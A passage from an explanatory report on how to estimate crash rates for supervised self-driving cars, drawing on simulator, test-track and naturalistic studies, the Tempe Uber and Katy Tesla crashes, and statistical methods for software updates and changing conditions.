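*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another 2026 simulator study, compared people supervising a hands-off Level 2 car with people driving manually. Faced with the same hazards, the supervisors started their first manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. Some of the delay therefore comes from supervising itself, so reaction times from ordinary driving would underestimate how long supervisors take to respond.

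### What changes in a laboratory

None of these experiments reproduces the long wait between failures on a real road. Drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment faced a failure after 30 minutes. Drivers in George and colleagues' experiment faced one in every drive of about 100 seconds, and had been told that the system was still in development and that they would need to intervene. A test driver in a car that fails once every 75,000 miles would wait about three years for a failure. Drivers probably respond better when they expect a failure within minutes than when they haven't seen one for months.

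Participants also know that somebody is watching them. On the test track, a safety driver and a researcher sat behind them, which may have made them more careful, or less worried, since few people expect a researcher to let them come to harm. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the track, with no traffic and an inflatable car, lacked realism, but note that a more realistic test would put people in danger. These conditions could make drivers respond in time more or less often than they would on public roads, and nobody has measured the difference.

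Repeating the test on the same person doesn't solve the problem, because after the first surprise failure the participant is watching for the next one. Each volunteer therefore supplies only one fully informative trial. The 3,000 trials needed to set an upper limit of one miss in 1,000 would require about 40 experiments the size of Victor and colleagues'.

The staged hazards are also few, and researchers choose them because they are difficult. On the road, the miss probability is an average over every kind of failure that the car produces, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 95% of a car's failures leave plenty of time and supervisors miss one in 1,000 of those. The other 5% resemble the obstacle on the test track, and supervisors miss 28%:

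0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.28 ≈ 0.015

That is about one miss in 67 failures. If only 1% of failures were of the difficult kind, equally good supervisors would miss about one in 260. An analyst who knew exactly how people perform in every staged situation would still need road data on how often each situation occurs and how much time it leaves to respond.

### The 20-of-20 test

Car engineers have long had to judge whether ordinary drivers can keep control when a component fails, a property they call controllability. In one customary test, 20 drivers each face the fault, and the design passes only if all 20 cope. The exact form of the rule of three gives the miss probability that such a result still allows:

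1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Even if all 20 drivers in a test cope, as many as one in seven drivers overall might still fail to. A test of this size does catch serious problems: if drivers crashed as often as they did on Victor and colleagues' track, all 20 would avoid a crash in only about one test in 650. But a fault that 5% of drivers can't handle would go undetected in 36% of tests, and one that 1% can't handle would go undetected in 82%.

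The 20-driver test may be good enough for a component that hardly ever fails. If a steering fault occurs once in a billion miles, even a 14% chance of losing control adds very little risk. But an automated car fails much more often. If it fails every 75,000 miles and supervisors miss 14% of failures, the missed failures cause a crash every 540,000 miles. If supervisors miss only one failure in 1,000, there is one such crash every 75 million miles. The 20-driver test could not distinguish between these two cases.

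Doubling the number of drivers only halves the bound. The drivers also have to resemble the people who will supervise the car, and they have to face the fault in the conditions where it will occur. A test of 300 alert volunteers in daylight would reveal little about tired owners at night.

### Test drivers and owners

Test drivers should miss fewer failures than owners because developers select, train and often monitor them. According to Dixit and colleagues, Google told California that its drivers had to prove their skills on hazards such as a rain simulator and a traffic circle. Owning the car may also slow a driver's response. Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research on ordinary braking in which people took about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own cars than in test vehicles. At 45 mph, a car travels more than five metres in that time.

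Nobody knows how much better test drivers are than ordinary drivers at supervising, because studies of the two groups measured different things. The data on test drivers are reaction times after a warning, mostly from 2014 and 2015, and counts of the crashes they prevented. The data on owners and other ordinary drivers come from MIT's recordings and the experiments with silent failures. No published experiment seems to have staged silent failures for working test drivers.

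In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, 28% of participants crashed even though they had been told what the system couldn't do. Test drivers get far more than a briefing, and that may make a large difference. But an analyst who divides the 28% by ten or by 100 to account for their training has no data to support either number.

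## Combining the two figures when each depends on the other

Replays give an estimate of the autonomy failure rate, and staged failures give a rough estimate of the miss probability. Multiplying the two can produce a badly wrong crash rate even when both come from the same fleet, because supervisors miss more failures in some cars and conditions than in others.

### Supervising a car that rarely fails

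Koopman and Osyk argue that a supervisor's performance depends on how often the software fails. They describe five regions, from a car that hardly works to one that almost never fails:

1. The software fails dangerously every few seconds, for example by trying to run off the road. The supervisor should stop the test and demand more development, so Koopman and Osyk assume that nobody would take such a car onto public roads.
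2. The software fails moderately often but works, or errs harmlessly, most of the time. The supervisor probably stays alert, because the next failure may be only seconds or minutes away. The main risks are a badly chosen or badly executed response and, eventually, fatigue.
3. The software fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to cause a lot of crashes.
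4. The software fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures. It is almost safe enough to drive alone, and even a fairly disengaged supervisor can cope if the car gives enough warning.
5. The software essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case that belief proves wrong, and it is hard to know how well they would do.

Koopman and Osyk consider the car that fails infrequently the most dangerous to test. They illustrate this with two hypothetical curves, one for better supervision and one for worse. On the curve for worse supervision, the test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver over a range of failure rates.

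Some invented figures show how the middle can be the worst place to be:

| The car fails once every | Supervisors miss | Missed failures cause one crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 million miles |
| 1 million miles | 1 in 5 | 5 million miles |

When this car improves from a failure every 100 miles to one every 10,000, it crashes ten times as often under supervision, because the probability that the supervisor misses a failure rises 1,000-fold. With the next hundredfold improvement, that probability rises only 20-fold, so the crash rate falls to a fifth of its previous level.

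The crash rate rises whenever the miss probability grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. That can't continue forever, because the miss probability can't exceed 100%. If the software fails once every 50 million miles, its failures cause at most one crash per 50 million miles, even if the supervisor misses all of them.

Whether the middle case is the worst depends on numbers nobody has measured. If supervisors of the car that fails every 10,000 miles missed one failure in 2,000 instead of one in 100, car and supervisor together would crash once per 20 million miles and would be the safest of the three pairs. If supervisors missed more than one in 50, the pair would crash more often than human drivers, who have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles.

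The danger for an analyst is using a miss probability from an earlier version of the car. Suppose the developer measures its supervisors while the car still fails every 100 miles and finds that they miss one failure in 100,000. It then improves the software to one failure every 10,000 miles and multiplies:

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

The developer expects one crash per billion miles, but in the invented example the true rate is one per million.

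Pooling the data from both versions doesn't help much. Over a million miles each, the early version fails 10,000 times and supervisors miss an average of 0.1 failures, while the improved version fails 100 times and they miss an average of one. The pooled miss probability is 1.1 in 10,100, or about one in 9,200. That is about 92 times too low for the improved version, because nearly all the failures in the pooled data came from the early version.

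Research on other kinds of automation supports the direction of the claim. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites earlier findings that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. It also cites evidence of complacency among people monitoring automation in air traffic control, aviation and on a passenger ship that ran aground. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating cues for drivers, quotes the researcher Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over when needed.

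None of this shows how a supervisor's probability of missing a failure changes with the car's failure rate. To find out, researchers would have to measure that probability at several failure rates with similar supervisors, and each measurement would take thousands of failures.

### Attention over weeks of driving

Road studies have instead measured whether drivers pay less attention as they get used to a car, which is easier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has run several of these studies with MIT. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the figures IIHS published after correcting errors in how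 it had coded the video.

A larger study followed 29 Volvo drivers for four weeks each. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than with it off. Volvo updated the software during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month; the third didn't, but it was already distracted more than 30% of the time.

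In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, or one every three miles, though in about half of these cases the driver had a hand on the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%.

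In the study, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel around the time of the reminders. They had learned when the reminder would come and how to silence it, so a company that counted only escalated warnings would wrongly think its supervisors had improved. Drivers also differed widely, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 warnings that escalated until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot.

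By contrast, *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) found that yawning, heavy eyelids and other signs of fatigue were no more common with automation than on days when drivers were told not to use it. Researchers gave 30 commuters in Utah a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks and told them to drive without automation on one randomly chosen day each week.

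Signs of tiredness were more common with automation than when drivers had chosen to drive manually. Cooper and colleagues suggest that drivers switch the system off in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, when they are also more alert. Without control days, researchers could therefore blame the automation for tiredness caused by easy roads. The same problem may affect the IIHS comparisons of driving with and without Pilot Assist.

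It does not explain why drivers became more distracted over the month, but some of that increase may have come from drivers growing comfortable in a borrowed car with cameras in it. Cooper and colleagues found that their drivers used their phones more each week, whether or not the automation was on. However, attention warnings also became more frequent, which the researchers tentatively attributed to more relaxed monitoring.

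Studies disagree on how partial automation affects drivers' physical and mental state. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) measured heart rate and mental workload in 71 people driving on real roads and found no difference between manual and partly automated driving (*No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated*). But *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a study of a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac in which drivers' vigilance declined more with Level 2 automation than without it. The size of the decline varied a good deal between the cars, so a result from one car may not apply to another.

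These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a driver can be wide awake and still be reading a text message. There is fairly good evidence that drivers do more things besides watching the road as they get used to these systems, though some of the increase may not be due to automation. The evidence that automation makes them tired is weaker.

None of the studies counted missed failures or deliberately varied how often the software failed, so they don't test Koopman and Osyk's curve, but they do suggest how quickly people come to trust a car. Each Tesla driver in the IIHS study covered only about 860 miles on Autopilot. By the rule of three, a car that has gone 860 miles without a dangerous failure could still average one every 290 miles.

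### Situations that are hard for both

Multiplying two averages also goes wrong when the software tends to fail in situations where people do badly. To take rounder figures than for the test-track obstacle, suppose supervisors miss one in 1,000 of the easy 90% of failures and one in five of the hard 10%:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

That is about one miss in 48 failures, roughly 21 times the rate measured in a test using only easy cases. The hard cases are a tenth of the failures but account for 96% of the misses. If the car fails every 10,000 miles, the analyst who tested only easy cases expects one crash per 10 million miles, but the true rate is one per 480,000.

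Including hard cases in the test is not enough if the analyst gives them the wrong weight. Say 10% of the car's miles are in fog, and the hard failures are the ones that happen there. Weighting the test results by miles gives the same one in 48. But if the software fails nine times as often per mile in fog as in clear weather, half of all its failures happen in fog:

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1005

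The supervisor now misses one failure in ten, although nothing about the supervisor has changed. To avoid the error, an analyst has to multiply within each set of conditions first and add up afterwards:

**crashes from missed failures per mile = sum, over all conditions, of (share of miles × autonomy failure rate × miss probability)**

Combining the figures separately for each driving condition requires a failure rate and a miss probability for fog, another pair for clear nights, and so on. Each estimate comes from a smaller sample than the overall average does.

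Poor visibility is probably hard for both the car and the person supervising it. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over concerns that FSD may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. The simulator study with six silent failures per driver found that people also supervise less well in the dark.

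Owners can weaken this link by choosing when to use the software. According to The Drive, the MIT researchers who studied Autopilot defined "functional vigilance" to include this choice as well as the ability to notice danger. The commuters in Utah used automation less as conditions got worse. A test driver assigned to try the software in heavy rain has less choice.

Software also fails at things that people find easy, and in those cases the supervisor may do better than average. For example, software may mishandle a plastic bag blowing across the road, which a person would easily recognize. Lidar and radar can detect objects in the dark before a person would see them. The overlap between what is hard for the car and what is hard for the supervisor therefore depends on the car's sensors and software, so an analyst can't apply a figure from another company's car.

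### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB report reconstructs the crash from the car's data and its cameras, including one that faced the test driver, whom Uber called the operator.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

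Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to wait one second in an emergency, without an alert, before braking, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually.

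Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with the emergency braking on, varying the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Neither system would brake in an emergency, so the operator had to. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

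The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. The range is wide because the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. Streetlights lit the road, and in a test four nights later, a police officer driving at 5 mph could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. So the situation was hard for the software but probably not for an attentive driver.

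The car and the operator failed together for other reasons. Uber's design left the operator to deal with the most urgent emergencies without a warning, and the NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had sounded an alert that the software was disengaging, and she had taken over within three seconds, so testing her responses to alerts would not have revealed the problem.

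Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then removed the second person and had the remaining operator take notes on a tablet, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB found that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the operator more to do, including tasks that required looking away from the road.

It is hard to say how much protection the second person gave. If that person would miss one failure in ten, adding them cuts the probability of a missed failure to a tenth, but only if the two people's lapses are unrelated. Two people who have watched the same car drive well for hours may both stop paying attention. On the other hand, having a colleague in the next seat makes it harder to do something distracting, such as watching television.

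The board also criticised how Uber oversaw its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely checked the video, usually only after someone reported a problem, and kept records only when they found a violation. Without knowing how many hours they checked, nobody can turn 18 violations into a rate. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

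It is tempting to calculate a death rate from the crash. Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times:

50,000 × 11.2 = 560,000 miles

One death in 560,000 miles is about 160 times the human rate of one per 92 million, but choosing this route because somebody died there guarantees a high rate. A fairer denominator would be all the miles that Uber's cars drove with a single operator, on every route. Even without that bias, the 95% confidence interval for one event in 560,000 miles runs from one per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million.

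The crash can't give a miss probability either, because it is a single miss and nobody counted the failures that Uber's operators had caught. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so either the software or the operators must have handled many of these encounters.

A single crash can disprove an assumption, such as the belief that three weeks of training and a ban on phones will keep an operator watching the road. The video is more useful than the crash for estimating a rate. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down seven times for at least three seconds each. A failure like this one would have been hard to catch if it had happened at the start of any of those glances. A company could count such glances on thousands of uneventful trips.

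### Crashes that supervisors cause

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, where it had to turn right, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary finding, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged FSD but adds that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

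Nobody has established why the driver overrode Full Self-Driving. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that he said he had "passed out", and that nobody pressed the brake in the final minutes before the crash. He faces a manslaughter charge, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

On the evidence so far, the crash belongs among the "other crashes" in the formula, not among the autonomy failures that a supervisor missed. It doesn't show that the software makes such crashes more common, because people press the wrong pedal or lose consciousness in ordinary cars too. Testing that would require comparing the number of such crashes per mile with and without FSD.

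A supervisor can also cause a crash while trying to prevent one. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one of them, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle, steered away and hit a parked car. That may have been the right choice, since a head-on collision would have been much worse.

The seconds after a takeover can be risky even when the supervisor does nothing wrong. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 recorded takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in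 the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This means that a log entry showing a prompt takeover doesn't prove that the takeover succeeded. It doesn't show that taking over made things worse, because the gap was already closing, braking takes time to work, and the recordings can't show what the software would have done. The time of the switch is also an imprecise measure of when the driver reacted. Wang and Zhou found that drivers had started to act before the system disengaged in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering.

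The number of crashes caused by takeovers depends on the number of takeovers, including needless ones. Suppose supervisors take over every 200 miles and one takeover in 50,000 causes a crash. Takeovers then cause one crash per 10 million miles, however rarely the software fails. Telling supervisors to intervene sooner should reduce the number of failures they miss, but it also gives them more chances to cause a crash.

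The crashes that supervisors cause matter more as the software improves. In the hypothetical car that fails every million miles, supervisors catch four failures in five, so they prevent one crash every 1.25 million miles. If they also cause one crash every 10 million miles, they prevent eight times as many as they cause. If the software improves until it fails every 20 million miles, supervisors can prevent at most one crash in that distance. They would cause two at the same rate as before, so the car would crash less often without them.

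## Keeping the estimate valid as the car and its use change

An estimate of the combined crash rate applies to the car, its supervisors and its roads as they were when the data was collected, and all three keep changing. Developers update the software during the count, often to fix faults found during it, and a fix can introduce a new fault. Fleets move to other cities, higher speeds and worse weather. Tesla moved monitors from the passenger seat to the driver's seat, Uber cut its crews from two people to one, and owners come to trust their cars. Each of these changes in supervision can alter the miss probability even if the driving software stays the same.

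### Google's contacts by year

Google's thirteen simulated contacts show how far a rate can move in 14 months:

| Period | Miles | Simulated contacts | Miles per contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | 53,428 | 8 | 6,700 | 3,400 to 15,000 |
| January to November 2015 | 370,903 | 5 | 74,000 | 32,000 to 229,000 |
| Both together | 424,331 | 13 | 32,600 | 19,000 to 61,000 |

The pooled rate is a fifth of the rate in late 2014 and more than twice the rate in 2015, and its 95% interval contains neither. The drop between the two periods is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the rate had been constant, the probability of eight or more of the thirteen contacts occurring in the first eighth of the miles would be about one in 22,000. But the 2015 rate is uncertain by a factor of seven, because it comes from only five contacts.

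The car probably kept improving during 2015 as well. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) reports that Google went 230,000 miles from April to November without a simulated contact. It rightly calls the stretch cherry-picked, but the stretch also means that all five of the year's contacts came in the first 141,000 miles. If the contact rate had been steady, the chance of that would have been less than 1%.

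Over the same period, faults that the software detected itself fell from one per 785 miles to one per 5,300, but takeovers that test drivers made for safety became slightly more common. Of the 69 safety takeovers, 29 came in the last five months, though the increase could be chance. Robohub reports that Chris Urmson, who headed engineering on the project, suggested that the contact rate might not keep falling as the cars moved to harder places.

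### Discarding or pooling the old miles

The most cautious choice after an update is to restart the mile count from zero. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that a developer generally shouldn't count miles driven before the last change that could affect safety. Road testing alone can rule out new faults only if the count restarts after every repair. A developer can avoid some of this repeated testing by adding a rigorous engineering analysis of the change, but can't assume that the repair did no harm.

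Restarting the count after each software change discards many miles of evidence. Tesla's driverless robotaxis had covered about 380,000 miles by July 2026 and 3.11 million by 18 October, so they were adding roughly 900,000 a month. If Tesla replaced the software every month and restarted the count each time, a version that injured nobody would support a bound of one injury crash per 300,000 miles, slightly worse than Tesla's figure of one per 342,000 for human drivers. The whole record gives a much better bound of one per 1,040,000, but using it assumes that the rate stayed the same from January to October.

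Discarding data misleads when a company drops failures because it has fixed them but keeps the failure-free miles that follow. Koopman, Kane and Black object that under this practice no failure ever counts, as long as somebody can explain how it was repaired. Suppose a car fails once every 25,000 miles, and its developer wants to show that it fails no more than once every 50,000. That takes 150,000 miles without a failure, and the car has only about a 1 in 400 chance of driving that far without one on a single attempt. But if the developer restarts the count after each failure, even with repairs that achieve nothing, the car will complete 150,000 failure-free miles after about 10 million miles on average, which a large fleet can drive quickly.

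Pooling old and new miles is sound only if the update left the rate unchanged. For an improving car, like Google's, the pooled rate is too high, which at least errs on the side of caution. After a bad update it is too low. Say a car has driven 900,000 miles with nine failures when an update makes it fail every 10,000 miles, and it then fails twice in the next 20,000:

920,000 / 11 ≈ one failure per 84,000 miles

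The 95% upper bound on the pooled rate is one failure per 51,000 miles, but the car now on the road fails at five times that rate.

### Extrapolating the trend

An analyst can instead assume that the car is improving and project the improvement forward. A reliability-growth model treats software as a collection of faults, each of which causes failures at random. Engineers try to remove a fault when it causes a failure, so the gaps between failures tend to get longer. The model estimates that trend from past gaps and uses it to predict the next gap.

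In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight such models to 528 disengagements that Waymo had reported over 51 months. Waymo gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month and repeated this to see whether the placement affected the results. The models' predictions differed, so the researchers judged each model by comparing its earlier predictions with what had happened next, and corrected those that had been consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Their best estimate for the end of the series was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

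Zhao and colleagues recommend using these forecasts to plan tests, not to decide whether a car is safe, partly because disengagements also become rarer when supervisors trust the software so much that they miss its mistakes.

The forecast is least reliable just after an update, when the developer most needs it, because it is based entirely on the miles between failures of older versions. Suppose an update raises a car's failure rate from one per million miles to one per 100,000. Until the new version first fails, after 100,000 miles on average, the model still predicts about one failure per million miles. Even one early failure is weak evidence that the update made the car worse, since the old version had about a 10% chance of failing within 100,000 miles.

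A growth model might still supply the prior belief for a Bayesian calculation, as Zhao and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper. An analyst would first have to remove the needless takeovers from the log and add the dangerous situations nobody noticed. The model's "99% confidence" predictions would also have to be right about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence.

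### Carrying confidence over to a new version

The remaining choice is to keep counting the old version's miles and state how likely it is that the new version is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied this kind of argument for systems replaced by ones that engineers believe are better. Zhao and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars, using the conservative Bayesian method described earlier for a car that doesn't change.

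In that earlier example, a developer with 90% prior confidence in its design goal needed 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car was at least as safe as a human driver. Suppose it has driven those miles and then installs a new version. To regain 95% confidence, the new version needs these further miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
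|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the 90% prior confidence applied directly to the old version but applies to the new version only through the comparison between them. If the developer could justify the same 90% directly for the new version, it could start again and would need only 69 million miles.

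The result depends on whether the developer can justify its confidence in the update. If it relied only on its past updates, the rule of three would require 300 updates, none of them harmful, to support 99% confidence. That is 25 years of monthly releases. Supporting 80% confidence would take 14 updates. The developer would also need to confirm that none of those updates had made the car worse, which would take many miles of driving per update.

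With this method, more good miles on the old version can also reduce confidence in the new one, a strange property that *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, by Salako, Strigini and Zhao, examines further. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that the update did no harm, and the new version hasn't driven at all. By the formula in the 2020 paper, confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver rises to almost 99% after 500 million death-free miles on the old version, but drops to 77% after 30 billion.

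This happens because the analyst hasn't said when the update would be harmful. In the worst case, the entire 1% of doubt is the probability that the old version was almost perfect and the update spoiled it. That probability rises the longer the old version drives without a death, because those miles are evidence that the old version was almost perfect.

Under a stronger assumption, more good miles on the old version never reduce confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) assumes that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. Its example is engineers adding an independent safety monitor, so that the new version fails only where the old one would have failed too. But until the new version has driven, confidence in it can't be guaranteed to exceed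 the analyst's confidence that it is no worse. An analyst who is 80% sure of that would still need about 144 million death-free miles on the new version to reach 95% confidence in it, however long the old one's record.

Few updates to a self-driving car fit that assumption well. Even an extra monitor can brake when there is no hazard and cause a rear-end collision. Retraining a neural network to recognise one kind of object can make it worse at recognising another. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change meant to improve a car's performance does not necessarily improve its safety.

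*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) estimates something easier, the probability that a fleet will have no accident over a limited future period. The developer can enlarge the fleet as the evidence grows. For example, suppose a fleet has driven a million miles without an accident. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accident rates as equally likely gives a 90% probability of driving another 111,000 without one, and a 50% probability of driving another million. Bishop and colleagues use a more conservative prior, and call the period over which the risk stays acceptable the confidence horizon.

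A growing fleet reaches the 111,000-mile horizon sooner. If each car drives 1,000 miles a month, 100 cars take about 33 days and 1,000 cars take about three days. The method suits a cautious roll-out of a finished car. But it assumes the probability of an accident stays constant, so it can mislead a developer that updates the software or enters a new city while enlarging the fleet.

### New roads and weather

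A change in where a car drives can alter its failure rate as much as a software update can. Driver assistance was for years mostly a highway feature, but the newest consumer systems drive from door to door, so city streets probably make up a growing share of supervised miles in consumer cars. If such a system fails once every 500,000 miles on highways and once every 50,000 in cities, raising the city share of its miles from 20% to 50% raises its overall rate from one failure per 179,000 miles to one per 91,000, even though the software is the same. Conversely, robotaxis that add highways to a city service look safer per mile without having improved.

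Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises calculations that treat all miles alike, including conservative Bayesian ones. These calculations can be too optimistic even when the cars have had no accidents.

Tesla's driverless record shows how this could happen, since only 3.6% of its miles were in rain. Suppose the cars really have one injury crash per 5 million miles in the dry and one per 100,000 in rain. Both rates are invented, but they would give Tesla's cars an 18% chance of reaching October without an injury, so the record doesn't rule them out. In a city where 15% of the miles are wet, the rate would be:

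0.85/5,000,000 + 0.15/100,000 ≈ one per 600,000 miles

That is well above the upper bound of one per 1,040,000 from the existing record, even though the bound was calculated correctly for the miles it covered.

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes calculating the estimate condition by condition, as in the previous section, for each car while it is in service. The car would take the accident rate for each set of conditions from the whole fleet's data, and its current share of miles in each from its own record of where it drives. A car that spends its days in heavy traffic would therefore get a different estimate from one on quiet roads. Popov could demonstrate the method only on invented examples, because the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany lack the necessary detail.

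An update can also change a car's mix of failures. Suppose a car brakes needlessly 90 times and fails to brake for an obstacle 10 times in every million miles, and an update changes both numbers to 40. Total failures drop by a fifth, but failures to brake, the more dangerous kind, quadruple. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log which doesn't distinguish the two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously.

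### The failures that repairs leave behind

Repeatedly driving a car and fixing whatever goes wrong is what aerospace engineers call "fly-fix-fly". Koopman, Kane and Black accept that this can improve safety, but say that it works best on a system that was nearly perfect to begin with. A developer that argues its car is safe because it has fixed every failure seen on the road would have to show that it found the true cause of each one, that the fixes added no new faults, and that few failures remain to be discovered. The first of these is especially hard to show when the fix is to retrain a neural network.

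Whether few faults remain after repairs depends on how many different ones the car started with. Suppose two hypothetical cars each fail once every 10,000 miles. One has ten faults that each cause a failure every 100,000 miles, and the other has 10,000 faults that each cause one every 100 million miles. Engineers permanently repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. After a million miles, the first car almost certainly has no faults left. The second has had only about 100 repaired, so its failure rate has fallen by only 1%, and halving it would take about 70 million miles.

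Koopman, Kane and Black expect self-driving cars to resemble the second car. They define an edge case as a rare situation that needs special attention from the designers. Some edge cases would seem strange to anyone, such as an unexpected animal on a highway. Others look ordinary to a person, such as a light haze that confuses the car's perception. An edge case can also affect many cars at once, as when pedestrians wear costumes all over a city on the same evening or a wildfire fills the area with smoke.

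Simulation can test a car on rare events without waiting for them to happen, but somebody has to think of those events first. If engineers revise the software until it passes a fixed set of simulated tests, they remove the faults those tests can find, but the car may still fail in a situation that differs only slightly from a tested one.

Repairs also leave supervisors with failures that are rarer, more varied and less like the ones they have practised on, because engineers find and fix the common faults first. A test driver who has learned that the car handles hill crests badly will be ready at the next crest, but that experience doesn't help with a fault that no driver has met before.

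The previous section's example, in which supervisors missed one in 1,000 easy failures and one in five hard ones, shows how much this can matter. Suppose engineers now repair every easy failure, 90% of the total, and none of the hard ones:

| | Miles per failure | Share missed | Miles per crash from missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 10,000 | 2.1% | 480,000 |
| After the repairs | 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |

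The failure rate falls by 90% but the crash rate falls by only 4%, even though the supervisors are as good as before. An analyst who combined the new failure rate with the old miss probability would expect one crash per 4.8 million miles.

### Testing with larger fleets

Another of Koopman, Kane and Black's objections is that fixing faults one by one takes an infeasible amount of driving. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* argued more generally in 1993 that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could show that they are. This objection has weakened for cars. Robohub suggested as early as 2016 that Tesla could gather evidence unusually fast because its customers supervise the system. If a system then went several million miles without failing, the company might reasonably claim that it was safe to run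 unsupervised, at least on the kinds of road where customers had used it.

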